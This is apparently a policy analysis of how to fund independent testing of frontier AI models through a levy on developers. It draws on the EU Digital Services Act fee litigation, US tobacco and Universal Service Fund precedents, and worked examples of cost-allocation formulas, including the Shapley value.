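The Commission can designate a service for the list once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The list had 23 platforms and two search engines in June 2026. In August the Commission added Reddit and Roblox as platforms and ChatGPT as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot on the list, according to *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026). OpenAI therefore now belongs to a group that pays a levy, but the levy funds the supervision of services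 that people already use rather than tests of models before release.

The Commission divides the cost in proportion to users. In simplified form, C is the total cost, U is a service's average monthly users in the EU and T is the part of the year for which it was on the list:

Basic fee = C × (U × T) ÷ (the sum of U × T for all services)

No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide profit in the preceding financial year, and the Commission uses the group's profit if the provider belongs to one. A provider that made a loss pays nothing. The Commission charges any amount above the ceiling to the other providers, again in proportion to their users. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) requires the Commission to repeat the calculation until it has allocated the full cost.

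Suppose supervision costs €40 million and four providers each run one service for the whole year:

| Provider | Monthly users | Profit | Basic fee | Ceiling | Final fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 million | €60 billion | €20 million | €30 million | €24.6 million |
| B | 100 million | €21 billion | €10 million | €10.5 million | €10.5 million |
| C | 60 million | Loss | €6 million | €0 | €0 |
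| D | 40 million | €20 billion | €4 million | €10 million | €4.9 million |

The other three have to cover C's €6 million. B's share of that would be about €1.8 million, but B reaches its ceiling after paying €500,000 more, so A and D split the rest. A ends up paying 23% more than its basic fee.

Meta complained that companies with vast numbers of users can avoid the fee by making a loss, according to PYMNTS's *EU Court Tells Commission to Redraft Digital Services Act Fee Rules* (2025). The Commission justifies the ceiling on the grounds that a fee should reflect a provider's ability to pay. But a loss is a poor measure of ability to pay when a technology company is spending billions raised from investors on growth.

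OpenAI could benefit from this rule. Its contribution cannot exceed 0.05% of its annual net income, as TechRepublic's *EU to Classify ChatGPT as VLOSE Under Digital Services Act* noted before the designation. If OpenAI makes a loss, it will owe nothing however many Europeans use ChatGPT, and companies such as Google and Meta will pay more. Its first substantial bill could not come before 2027, because a designation takes effect four months after the Commission notifies the provider and the Commission announced this one on 31 August.

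The ceiling also limits the total that can be collected. To collect the €54.8 million it charged in 2025, the Commission needed providers with combined profits of at least €110 billion. The big platform companies earn enough for that, but a group of AI developers might not. If most of them lost money, the few profitable ones could all reach their ceilings without covering the full bill.

Every provider paid its 2025 fee on time. Meta expected its fee for 2024 to be €11 million, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). The Commission expected supervision to cost €58.2 million in 2025 but spent only €42.6 million, partly because it hired staff later than planned. It will deduct the surplus of €15.7 million from its estimate of 2027 costs, so it plans to charge only €42.9 million in 2026.

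The deduction helps the providers on the list in 2026, which are not quite the same as those that overpaid in 2024. Stripchat, a pornography site that the Commission took off the list in 2025, would get nothing back this way. A company that leaves a levy with only five payers should get back its share of any surplus, which could be millions of dollars.

### The Meta and TikTok judgments

On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set the 2023 fees for TikTok and for Meta's Facebook and Instagram. Foo reports in *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* that the companies had argued the Commission's method led to disproportionate fees. The court decided the cases on the narrower ground that the Commission had put its method of counting users in the wrong kind of legal document.

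Article 43 requires the Commission to set out the detailed method for calculating the fees in a delegated act, which supplements an EU law with general rules. The Commission must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can then object before the act takes effect. The Commission uses implementing acts to apply rules to particular cases, such as setting TikTok's fee.

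The Commission's delegated act of 2023 contained the formula but very little about how to find U, the number of users. It allowed the Commission to use figures reported by the provider, information it had requested or "any other information available". For the 2023 fees, the Commission relied particularly on data from the companies SensorTower and Similarweb, and attached its counting method to each provider's bill, according to the EU's *Judgment of the General Court* (2025) in TikTok's case.

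The court accepted much of this. Providers had counted their users in different ways, and some had claimed that their methods were confidential, so the Commission had good reason to apply one method to all of them. It did not have to prefer the companies' own figures. The judges also pointed out that the fee depends on each service's size relative to the others. If one method overstated every service's users by 20%, no service's share would change.

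But a provider's fee depends so heavily on its user count that the court considered the counting method an essential part of the fee calculation, so the method belonged in the delegated act. The Commission objected that it would have to keep updating the act as estimation methods changed, and that it had to protect confidential business data. The court rejected both arguments because the Commission had not shown that its method was too detailed for a delegated act, and the document it attached to the bills did not contain the confidential data.

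In another case, Stripchat reported about 31 million users after deducting 49% of its visitors, who it said had left after viewing one page. The Commission rejected the deduction, arguing that the figures already excluded such visits, and used about 62 million. If the Commission had calculated a fee from its own count, Stripchat's basic fee would have been roughly twice as high as under the company's count. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the General Court upheld Stripchat's designation in October 2026, although the Commission had never prescribed a counting method.

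The DSA says that the Commission "may" adopt a method for counting users for designations but "shall" adopt one for fees, so the Commission can designate a company without a prescribed method but cannot divide the fee without one. In *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech*, Brandstätter (2026) warned that the lack of a clear method also leaves smaller services unsure whether they have crossed the 45 million threshold.

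Meta and TikTok did not get their money back. The EU General Court had found no error in the obligation to pay, and it feared that immediate refunds would leave the Commission without enough money to supervise the platforms. The court kept the annulled decisions in effect while the Commission corrected the method, for no more than 12 months after the judgments became final. The Commission must adopt a counting method in a delegated act before it can reissue the bills.

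The Commission instead appealed in Meta's case on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*, and also in TikTok's case, according to MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026). The 12 months do not start while the appeals are pending. As of 10 November 2026, the Commission had adopted no delegated act on counting users and still based its estimate of the fees for 2027 on the 2023 regulation.

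More companies have sued over the fees. In March 2026 the Commission counted 11 pending cases, including the two appeals, involving companies such as Google, Amazon and Zalando. The General Court did not rule on TikTok's objections to the profit ceiling, so that dispute could return even if the Commission settles how to count users.

### Tobacco companies in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) funds its tobacco regulation entirely with fees from tobacco companies. Congress created these fees in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 and wrote the total for each year into the law. The total rose from $85 million in fiscal 2009 to $712 million in fiscal 2019, and the Act fixed it at that level for all later years. The FDA therefore doesn't have to defend an annual estimate of its costs, but inflation reduces what the money buys.

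The Act charges manufacturers and importers of six classes of product: cigarettes, cigars, snuff, chewing tobacco, pipe tobacco and roll-your-own tobacco. The FDA first divides the total among the classes, using a method from a 2004 law that made tobacco companies pay for ending a system of farm quotas. It then divides each class's portion among companies by market share:

Company's fee = total × class percentage × company's share of the class

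Cigarettes account for by far the largest share. If that share were 85%, cigarette companies would owe a total of $605.2 million a year, and a company with 40% of the cigarette market would owe about $242 million of that, in quarterly payments. Companies send the FDA monthly sales figures and copies of their excise tax filings, which help it check those figures.

E-cigarettes do not fit this formula. In August 2016 the FDA extended its regulation to e-cigarettes, cigars and pipe tobacco. It could charge cigar and pipe tobacco companies because the 2009 Act already had classes for them. The Act had no class for e-cigarettes, and the 2004 method gave no percentage for them, so the FDA concluded that it had no authority to charge their makers.

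The FDA has received applications covering millions of e-cigarette products, and it also has to pursue companies that sell e-cigarettes without permission. Companies in the six classes pay for all of this work, even if they make no e-cigarettes. Reynolds American pays fees on its cigarettes but not on its Vuse e-cigarettes.

The first Trump administration and the Biden administration both asked Congress to let the FDA charge e-cigarette makers and to raise the annual fee total by about $100 million. Congress had agreed to neither by the end of 2025. The FDA needed both changes. If Congress only added a class for e-cigarettes and assigned it 10% of the total, e-cigarette makers would pay $71.2 million and the other companies would pay $71.2 million less. The fees would be fairer, but the FDA would have no more money to review e-cigarettes.

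An AI law that divided the levy among chatbots, image generators and coding tools could become outdated much faster than the tobacco law did. It would be safer to charge developers for any frontier model, whatever product they build with it, or to let the authority add classes and adjust the percentages.

### The Universal Service Fund

The Universal Service Fund subsidises telephone and internet access for rural areas, people on low incomes, schools, libraries and rural health clinics. It costs more than $8 billion a year, far more than any proposal for AI testing would cost, and almost all of the money goes to subsidies rather than supervision. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 requires companies that provide telecommunications between states to contribute. Most pass the charge on to customers as a separate line on the phone bill.

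The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the percentage of revenue that telecommunications companies owe the Universal Service Fund each quarter. The rate is roughly the fund's projected needs divided by the interstate and international telecommunications revenue that the companies expect to collect from customers. If the fund needs $2 billion and that revenue is $8 billion, the rate is 25%, and a company with $100 million in revenue owes $25 million. If the revenue falls to $5 billion and the fund still needs $2 billion, the rate rises to 40% and the same company owes $40 million.

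The real rate has risen in much the same way, from under 6% in early 2000 to more than 36% in 2025. Customers have replaced long-distance calls with internet services, and broadband revenue does not count toward contributions. A levy on chatbot subscriptions could have the same problem if developers earned most of their revenue from advertising or from agents billed by the task.

Consumers' Research, a conservative advocacy group, challenged the arrangement. It argued that Congress had given away its power to tax, because the 1996 Act set neither a rate nor a maximum. It also objected that a private non-profit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, prepares the forecasts that determine the rate. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that these two features together made the arrangement unconstitutional.

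The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025. Under the Court's long-standing test, Congress can leave decisions to an agency if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, found one in the requirement that the fund's support be "sufficient". She read the word to mean that the FCC must raise enough to pay for the programmes but no more. The Act also identifies whom the fund should help and gives the FCC criteria for choosing the services to subsidise.

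The majority saw no need for a dollar cap, partly because Congress could satisfy such a rule by setting a cap too high to limit anything. It also accepted the private company's role because the company does the calculations and the FCC makes the final decision. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the three dissenters, regarded the contributions as taxes and would have required Congress to decide how much the FCC could raise.

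The majority relied on an earlier decision about a levy much more like one for AI testing. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld fees that pipeline companies paid for a federal safety programme. Congress had told the Transportation Department which measures it could use to divide the cost among companies, such as miles of pipeline and the volume transported. It had also limited total fees to 105% of the programme's appropriation. The court ruled that the limits on what Congress can leave to an agency are the same whether a charge is a fee or a tax.

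### Legal authority for an AI levy

An American agency could not bill AI developers under existing general law. The Independent Offices Appropriation Act of 1952 lets federal agencies charge for services, and in the early 1970s the FCC used it to bill cable television companies 30 cents per subscriber each year for the cost of regulating them. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), ruling that an agency could use the statute to charge a company for a benefit the company received, but not to recover the cost of protecting the public.

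Under that reading, the federal testing center might be able to charge a developer for a test the developer requested, but it could not divide the cost of its permanent staff and test suites among the whole industry. A levy for those shared costs would need a new law that identified the payers and the activity and made payment compulsory.

### A limit on the amount

After *Consumers' Research*, Congress would probably not have to put a dollar figure in that law. Limiting the levy to "the reasonable cost of evaluating frontier models before release" would give the authority a principle that developers could ask a court to enforce. A law that let the authority collect whatever it considered appropriate for AI safety would be much easier to challenge, because nobody could tell when the authority had collected too much.

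A dollar cap would give the levy more legal protection, since three justices wanted Congress to set the amount and a future court might agree with them. Unlike the fixed total for tobacco fees, the cap could rise with inflation and the number of models the authority has to test.

### A formula in the correct legal form

The Commission adopted its formula in the correct form but lost to Meta and TikTok over a missing definition. An AI authority could easily make the same mistake by adopting a regulation that divides costs by training compute, then deciding separately for each bill how to estimate that compute. A developer that reported 2 × 10^25 operations and received a bill based on 4 × 10^25 would have good grounds to object. The regulation should therefore explain how the authority measures compute and which figure it uses when a developer's estimate differs from an outside one.

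In the United States, an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before adopting it. New York's State Administrative Procedure Act counts an agency statement that prescribes a fee as a rule, so DIGIT, the state's new AI office, would take a risk if it billed developers before publishing its formula. Rulemaking takes months, which is another reason to start before the office knows exactly what it will spend.

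Legislators should also decide what happens if a court strikes down the formula. EU treaties expressly allow the courts to keep an annulled decision in effect. American courts sometimes leave a defective rule in place while an agency corrects it, but an AI authority could not count on that. If it had spent a $50 million levy on staff and computing power, refunds could force it to stop testing. The law could let the authority keep the money provisionally, recalculate each share under a corrected formula, and refund or bill the difference.

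### When a fee becomes a tax

Congress can impose both fees and taxes, so the distinction between them matters less for a federal levy that Congress has clearly authorised. The Constitution requires bills for raising revenue to start in the House of Representatives, but the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Munoz-Flores* (1990) that this rule does not cover a law that creates a particular programme and raises money to support it. That exception should apply to a levy that paid only for AI testing, but might not apply to one that also sent money to the treasury for general spending.

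State constitutions can be stricter. In California, a charge the state imposes is a tax unless it fits one of several exceptions, and a tax increase needs a two-thirds vote in each house of the legislature. One exception covers the reasonable cost of regulatory work such as investigations, inspections and audits. The state must prove that it charges no more than necessary, and that each payer's share bears a fair or reasonable relationship to the burden it creates or the benefit it receives.

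The last requirement affects the choice of formula. If California divided the cost of AI testing by total revenue, Google could argue that its income from search advertising had nothing to do with the cost of testing its models. If every developer paid an equal share, a small one could object that it created less work than a company with several models. The state could more easily defend a formula that accounted for how many models each developer had or how much testing they needed.

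The EU adopted the Digital Services Act under a treaty article that does not cover tax measures, which normally need the agreement of every member state. An AI levy adopted under the same article would be harder to challenge as a tax if it recovered only costs and the authority returned any surplus to the developers.

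## Dividing the cost of AI testing among developers

A small developer could owe $600,000 or $12 million for the same testing programme, depending on the formula used to divide the cost. New York's RAISE Act does not specify a formula. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would charge large frontier developers enough to cover the cost of registering them, but it does not specify a formula either. Under the bill, the largest developers would hire licensed evaluators themselves.

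Suppose a testing authority spends $60 million a year. It spends $36 million on shared costs such as permanent staff, test suites and secure facilities, and $24 million on testing 12 models at $2 million each. Five developers, A to E, must cover the total.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($ billion) | 60 | 30 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Spending on AI development ($ billion) | 40 | 35 | 15 | 7 | 3 |
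| Training compute (10^26 operations) | 20 | 20 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Models submitted | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The next table shows what each developer would owe, in millions of dollars, if the authority divided the whole $60 million according to a single measure. The last column shows how much more E would pay if it submitted a second, already-trained model, which would add $2 million to the authority's costs.

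| Divided by | A | B | C | D | E | Extra for E's second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0.4 |
| Revenue | 36 | 18 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| AI spending | 24 | 21 | 9 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 0.06 |
| Training compute | 24 | 24 | 6 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 0.08 |
| Number of models | 20 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |

### Equal shares

If the cost is divided equally, the authority needs only a list of developers, so no company can reduce its bill by adjusting its accounts. Two developers could still pay less by merging. If D and E merged, each of the four remaining developers, including the merged company, would pay $15 million a year. The merged company would pay $9 million a year less than D and E had paid together.

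A would pay 0.02% of its revenue and E would pay 1.2%, a share 60 times as large. A company near the levy's revenue threshold would also have a reason to stay below it. If the threshold were $500 million, a sixth company whose revenue grew from $499 million to $501 million would owe more than $10 million.

Equal shares do little to discourage testing, because E pays only a fifth of the cost of testing its second model. They make most sense for small costs that hardly vary between companies, such as processing a registration.

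### Revenue

Revenue is a rough guide to what a developer can afford, and each of the five developers would pay 0.06% of its revenue. Developer E would have almost no financial reason to hold back its second model, since the other developers would pay 99% of the cost of testing it. Developer A would pay 60% of the total bill, although it submits a third of the models.

When developers split the cost by revenue, it is hard to decide whose revenue to count. California and New York both include affiliates' revenue when deciding whether a developer is large. The California Department of Technology says that category is meant for "well-resourced" developers, and a rich parent company does make a developer well resourced. But counting affiliates' revenue can distort how the bill is divided. Suppose B earns its $30 billion from AI but belongs to a group that earns $300 billion, mostly from advertising.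 If the authority counted the whole group's revenue, B's bill would rise from $18 million to $48.6 million and A's would fall from $36 million to $9.7 million, although neither company had changed its models.

If the authority counted only AI revenue, companies could report some of it as revenue from other products. B might sell its chatbot as part of an office software package and attribute $10 billion of its AI revenue to the word processor. That would cut its bill to $13.3 million and raise A's to $40 million. The authority could divide the price of a package in proportion to the products' separate prices, but some AI products have no separate price. A developer that gives its models away would also pay very little, however much testing they needed.

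### Spending on AI

A formula based on spending would charge developers that have raised a lot of money but do not yet earn much more than a formula based on revenue would. Developer C spends $15 billion on AI and has $6 billion in revenue, so it would pay $9 million based on spending and $3.6 million based on revenue.

New York originally used a narrow version of this measure to decide which developers its law covered. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that the law, as signed in December 2025, applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Legislators planned to replace that spending threshold with the $500 million revenue threshold to match California's law.

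Capital spending alone would be a poor basis for a levy. Buying chips and building data centres counts as capital spending, but renting the same chips is an operating expense, so a developer that rented everything would pay nothing.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of a large developer avoids this problem by counting everything a company spends on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, however the company accounts for it. Officials would still have to decide how much of a data centre's cost was for developing models and how much for running them for customers. A developer could also rent chips from its parent company at an artificially low price.

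Large purchases would make the levies volatile. If D spent an extra $20 billion on a data centre in one year, its levy would rise from $4.2 million to $13.5 million that year and then fall back. The bill in Congress measures revenue and spending over the preceding 36 months. With a three-year average, D would pay about $7.7 million in each of three years.

Including spending on security and evaluation in the measure would make developers pay slightly more for being careful. Another $100 million of spending would add at most about $60,000 to a developer's bill. Legislators could exclude both categories, but companies would then have a reason to label ordinary engineering as security work.

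### Training compute

Dividing the cost in proportion to training compute would charge A and B $24 million each, although A earns twice as much as B. It would also charge ten times as much for a model trained with ten times as many operations. Such a model may need more tests, but it is unlikely to need ten times as many.

The law would also have to specify which operations to count. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that California and New York use a cumulative total for each model, including operations used for fine-tuning and later modifications. This is sensible for deciding whether one model has crossed a threshold, but adding up the totals for several models can count the same work more than once.

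Suppose a developer trains a base model with 10^27 operations and makes four models from it, using another 10^26 operations on each. The developer has performed 1.4 × 10^27 operations, but the four models' cumulative totals add up to 4.4 × 10^27 because they count the base model's training four times. A levy should count only the operations a developer performed during the year, and count each once.

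Measurement errors would affect every bill, not only those of developers near a threshold. If A's figure were 30% too low, the error that the European Commission's guidelines allow, A would save $4.9 million and B would pay $3.3 million more. The bills could also reveal developers' compute to their competitors, as strictly proportional fees could reveal chemical companies' production.

Developers could also reduce their bills through distillation. According to Mondaq, New York's original Act covered a distilled model if the computing power for it cost more than $5 million, compared with $100 million for other models. A similar rule could make a company subject to the levy, but a formula based on compute would still charge it very little for a model that might need the same tests as the larger original.

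The main advantage of basing the levy on training compute is that developers owe the money whether or not they submit a model for testing. Once they have trained a model, they save almost nothing by avoiding the test.

### Number of models

Charging by the number of models comes closest to charging for the evaluators' work, but it can discourage testing the most. Dividing the $60 million cost among 12 models gives a charge of $5 million each, although testing one more would add only $2 million to the total. If developer E submitted a second model, its bill would rise by $4.5 million and everyone else's would fall. E might therefore not submit the model if testing were voluntary. If testing were compulsory, it might delay the release or present the model as a minor update.

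Developers would also argue about what counts as a model. The EU counts versions that come from the same pre-training run as one model. If A's four submissions came from one run, that rule would cut A's bill from $20 million to $6.7 million for the same amount of testing. The FRONTIER Act would instead have the Commerce Department define a "substantial modification", which could include releasing a model's weights or adding a feature that requires a new risk assessment. Developers would fight much harder over that definition if each modification cost them $5 million.

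Charging per evaluation would be better than charging per model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators need to reassess a model when its developer deploys an updated version. Some of those reassessments will be much smaller than the first evaluation. The authority could charge $3 million for a full evaluation and $1 million for an update, and six of each would cover the $24 million.

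### Combining revenue and a charge for each model

The authority could combine two measures, dividing the $36 million of shared costs in proportion to revenue and charging developers $2 million for each model. A would owe $29.6 million, B $18.8 million, C $6.16 million, D $3.08 million and E $2.36 million.

E's second model would then cost E exactly what it cost the authority, and the other developers would neither gain nor lose. Disputes over bundled revenue would also involve less money. If B attributed $10 billion of its AI revenue to office software, it would save $2.8 million instead of $4.7 million.

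However, $2 million is still enough to discourage some voluntary submissions, and it takes a larger share of a small developer's revenue. E would pay 0.24% of its revenue and A about 0.05%.

### The airport game

Revenue shows what developers can afford but not which of them need a particular test. Economists have studied a similar problem at airports, where several airlines have to decide how much each should pay for a shared runway. The runway has to be long enough for the largest plane, and smaller planes can use it at no extra cost.

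*A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* (Littlechild and Owen, 1973) showed that a simple rule for airport landing charges gives each payer its Shapley value. This is the amount a payer adds to the total cost, averaged over every order in which the payers could join.

Suppose the shared $36 million consists of three parts:

| Shared cost | Developers that need it | Charge for each |
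|---|---|---|
| Basic test suite, $10 million | A, B, C, D, E | $2 million |
| Further tests, $14 million | A, B, C | $4.67 million |
| High-security testing, $12 million | A, B | $6 million |

If the developers join in the order E, C, A, D, B, then E adds $10 million for the basic suite, C adds $14 million for the further tests and A adds $12 million for high-security testing. D and B add nothing, because the authority already has everything they need. If B joins first, it adds the whole $36 million and the others add nothing.

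The five developers can be arranged in 120 orders. Each developer comes first in a fifth of them and adds the $10 million cost of the basic suite, so its average cost for that suite is $2 million. A, B and C are each the first to need the further tests in a third of the orders, so each adds an average of $4.67 million for those tests. A and B are each the first to need high-security testing in half of the orders, so each adds an average of $6 million for that testing.

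In practice the authority could divide each part equally among the developers that need it, without going through the orders. A and B would pay $12.67 million each, C $6.67 million, and D and E $2 million each. *Cost allocation and airport problems* (Thomson 2014), a survey of this research, observes that people often suggest this rule when they first encounter the problem. The rule is also a standard way to share the cost of irrigation ditches, where ranchers farther from the source need a longer ditch.

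With another $2 million for each model, the total bills would be $20.67 million each for A and B, $10.67 million for C, and $4 million each for D and E.

### Why the division is stable

Under the Shapley formula, no group of developers could save money by leaving and building its own facilities. D and E together pay $4 million toward shared costs, but a basic suite of their own would cost $10 million. C, D and E together pay $10.67 million and would have to spend $24 million if they left. A would have to spend the full $36 million if it left by itself.

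Equal shares of the $36 million fail this test. At $7.2 million each, D and E would pay a total of $14.4 million for a suite they could build for $10 million, so they would be subsidising A and B. Companies can't leave a compulsory levy, but Thomson considers the comparison meaningful even then. D and E would also cite it when lobbying for a different formula.

Dividing the shared costs by revenue is also stable, however, so stability is not a reason to prefer the Shapley value. A would pay $21.6 million, which is still less than $36 million, and every group would also pay less than its own facilities would cost.

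Dividing costs by revenue fails a different test, which sets a minimum for each payer. Thomson defines this minimum as what a payer would owe if everyone had the same needs as that payer and split the cost equally. If all five developers needed only the basic suite, each would pay $2 million. By revenue, D and E pay less than this toward shared costs, at $1.08 million and $360,000. The Shapley value passes both tests. *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees–Revisited* reports the stronger result that the Shapley value is the only way of dividing the cost of a runway that satisfies a set of natural properties.

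Those mathematical results do not settle whether a levy should be based on need. Under the Shapley formula, A and B pay the same amount because they need the same tests, although A earns twice as much. Anyone who thinks richer companies should pay more for public safety will object.

The formula can account for other differences if payers divide each part of the cost by weights instead of equally, a version Thomson describes. The authority could use the number of models as the weight, much as an airport charges for each landing. All 12 models would share the cost of the basic suite, the ten from A, B and C would share the cost of the further tests, and the eight from A and B would share the cost of the high-security testing. A and B would each pay $14.9 million toward shared costs, C about $4.5 million, and D and E about $830,000 each. But a second model would then cost E about $2.7 million,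 including $2 million for its own test, so the levy would again discourage additional models to some extent.

### Deciding which developers need which tests

To use the Shapley formula, the authority has to know what each part of the programme costs and which developers need it. Good accounts can provide the costs. Deciding who needs each test requires judging what the models can do, and a lot of money depends on that decision.

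If the authority decided that C did not need the further tests, C would save $4.67 million and A and B would each pay $2.33 million more. If it decided that C also needed high-security testing, C would pay another $4 million and A and B would save $2 million each. C would therefore have a reason to make its models look weak, and A and B would have a reason to tell the authority that C's models were dangerous. Basing the decision on the previous year's evaluations would limit these disputes, though it would undercharge a developer whose models had improved quickly.

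Developers' needs may also not form a sequence like runway lengths, since one developer might need tests for biological weapons and another might need tests for cyberattacks. The authority could still divide the cost of each set of tests equally among the developers that need it. The result would still be the Shapley value, but the authority would have more decisions to make and defend.

Some testing needs arise from how customers use a model. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts emails and also screens job applicants, where only the screening may warrant an independent evaluation. If a recruitment company's use of C's model made extra tests necessary, C could reasonably argue that the recruitment company should pay for them.

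A new authority probably won't know enough to use the Shapley formula for its first bills. It could start with a formula that combines revenue with a charge for each model, then make a rough Shapley calculation to check whether any developer was paying far more than its testing needs would explain. In the example, the two formulas produce charges within $2 million of each other for B, D and E. The combined formula charges A $8.9 million more than the Shapley formula and C $4.5 million less. The authority would have to justify A's higher charge by A's ability to pay.

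### Discounts, caps and minimum charges

If the authority reduces one developer's bill, the other developers or the treasury must cover the difference, or the evaluators must do less work. Under the combined formula, an 80% discount, like the one the EPA gives small businesses, would cut E's bill from $2.36 million to $472,000. If the other developers split the $1.9 million difference in proportion to revenue, A would pay about $1.1 million of it. The same discount on shared costs alone would save E only $288,000, because most of its bill is for testing its own model.

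The law would have to define a small developer. The EPA uses the number of employees, but an AI company with a few hundred employees can have $1 billion in revenue. The FRONTIER Act has two tiers that might work better. Over 36 months, a large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI, while a very large one has revenue above $5 billion and spends at least $10 billion. If E's revenue stayed at $1 billion a year, E would not count as a very large developer and could qualify for the discount. But it would lose the whole discount as soon as it moved up a tier.

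The authority could avoid defining small developers by testing every developer's first model of the year without a separate charge. That would move $10 million into the shared costs, bringing them to $46 million. E would pay $460,000, D $1.38 million, C $4.76 million, B $19.8 million and A $33.6 million. Affiliated companies would have to count as one developer. Otherwise, A could avoid the separate charges by setting up four subsidiaries and submitting one model from each.

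Caps can help large or small companies, depending on how legislators write them. A, the richest company, might argue that no company should pay more than 40% of the total, so that the authority does not depend too much on one payer. Under the combined formula, that cap would reduce A's bill from $29.6 million to $24 million. If its smaller competitors covered the $5.6 million difference in proportion to revenue, B would pay $23 million, C $7 million, D $3.5 million and E $2.5 million.

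A cap of 0.1% of each developer's revenue would help the smaller developers. C would pay $6 million, D $3 million and E $1 million. A and B would cover the remaining $1.6 million in proportion to their revenue, raising their bills to $30.7 million and $19.3 million. Unlike the profit ceiling on the EU's platform fee, this cap would still let the authority charge a developer that made a loss. But legislators could easily set it too low. At 0.05%, the five developers would pay at most $50 million in total, leaving $10 million of the programme unfunded.

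A minimum charge would ensure that a well-funded laboratory with little revenue contributed something. It can conflict with a revenue cap, so the law has to specify which takes precedence. Under a cap of 0.1% of revenue, a laboratory with revenue of $20 million would owe at most $20,000, even if it had raised $3 billion from investors. A $1 million minimum should override the cap in that case. The authority could use the extra money to reduce other developers' bills.

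### Whether a levy protects the largest developers

Large companies can absorb regulatory costs that might stop a smaller competitor from entering the market. Khan's warning about a tollbooth for startups is a version of this argument. In the example, it is a strong argument against equal shares but a fairly weak one against the combined formula.

With equal shares, E pays $12 million, the same as it would spend if it built the basic suite and tested its model alone, so it gains nothing from sharing the cost. A also pays $12 million, for testing that would cost it $44 million if it acted alone. A levy like this would favour the largest companies.

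With the combined formula, E pays $2.36 million. As a share of revenue, this is still almost five times what A pays, but it is small compared with the cost of building frontier models. To count as a large frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act, a company has to spend at least $1 billion over three years, or about $333 million a year. E's bill would be 0.7% of that annual amount, while the $12 million equal share would be 3.6%.

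A startup with $20 million in revenue and $3 billion from investors would be a harder case. If it joined as a sixth developer with one model, the combined formula would charge it just over $2 million, compared with $10.3 million under an equal split. The $2 million charge would be about a tenth of its revenue but less than 0.1% of the money it had raised, so it is unlikely to keep the startup out of the market.

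The effect on competition also depends on what would happen without a levy. If developers didn't have to test their models, any levy would be an extra cost. If testing were compulsory and each developer hired its own evaluator, a levy could help small developers by giving them cheap access to shared test suites. Private evaluators could also spread the cost of a suite over several clients, but a company with one model would have little bargaining power.

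Delays could harm small developers more than the levy. Suppose E expects its new model to bring in another $200 million a year. If a staff shortage at the authority delays the release by a month, E loses about $17 million in revenue, seven times its bill under the combined formula. A would still have three other models to sell during a delay. Small developers could therefore be better off with a slightly higher levy if the extra money paid for enough evaluators.

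Legislators can also exempt small companies from a levy, as New York does. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the bill's thresholds for compute, revenue and spending without a new law, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).

The authority could exempt a company from the levy and still test its models. If E did not have to pay, the other four developers could cover its $2.36 million, and A's bill would rise by about 5%. If the authority also stopped testing E's model, it would save $2 million, but the public would have no independent check on a model that might be as dangerous as one of A's.

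## Developers that do not register or pay

When legislators exempt a small developer, the authority knows in advance how much money it will have to find elsewhere, but other developers can cause a shortfall without warning. A company that should register may fail to do so, and one that has registered may refuse to pay. A developer may also fall below the law's thresholds, or operate from abroad with no office or assets that the authority can reach. A company that enters the market late can use tests that its competitors paid for years earlier.

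All developers that do not pay the levy free-ride, because they benefit from shared test methods and public trust in AI without paying for the testing behind them. But only those that owe the levy break the law by failing to register or pay. Penalties may persuade them to comply, but cannot be applied to developers that owe nothing, so legislators would have to extend the levy to those developers or fund their testing in another way.

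### The unpaid share

The five developers in the earlier example have revenues of $60 billion, $30 billion, $6 billion, $3 billion and $1 billion. If they split a $60 million bill in proportion to revenue, B owes $18 million. The table shows, in millions of dollars, what the other four would owe if they had to cover B's unpaid share.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five pay | 36 | 18 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 60 |
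| B does not pay, but evaluators test its models | 51.4 | 0 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 60 |
| B does not pay or submit its models | 44.6 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 52 |

The other developers' bills rise by 43% if the evaluators still test B's four models and by 24% if they don't. Skipping those tests saves the authority $8 million but leaves the second-largest developer's models without an independent check.

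When the levy is divided by revenue, the effect of a missing company depends heavily on its size. If E were missing instead of B, A would owe only about $360,000 more. Under equal shares, any missing company would leave $12 million unpaid.

If the other developers had to cover the shortfall, A would save up to $15.4 million a year by reporting B, and it probably knows more about B's models than any official does. A would have little reason to report B if the treasury always covered the shortfall.

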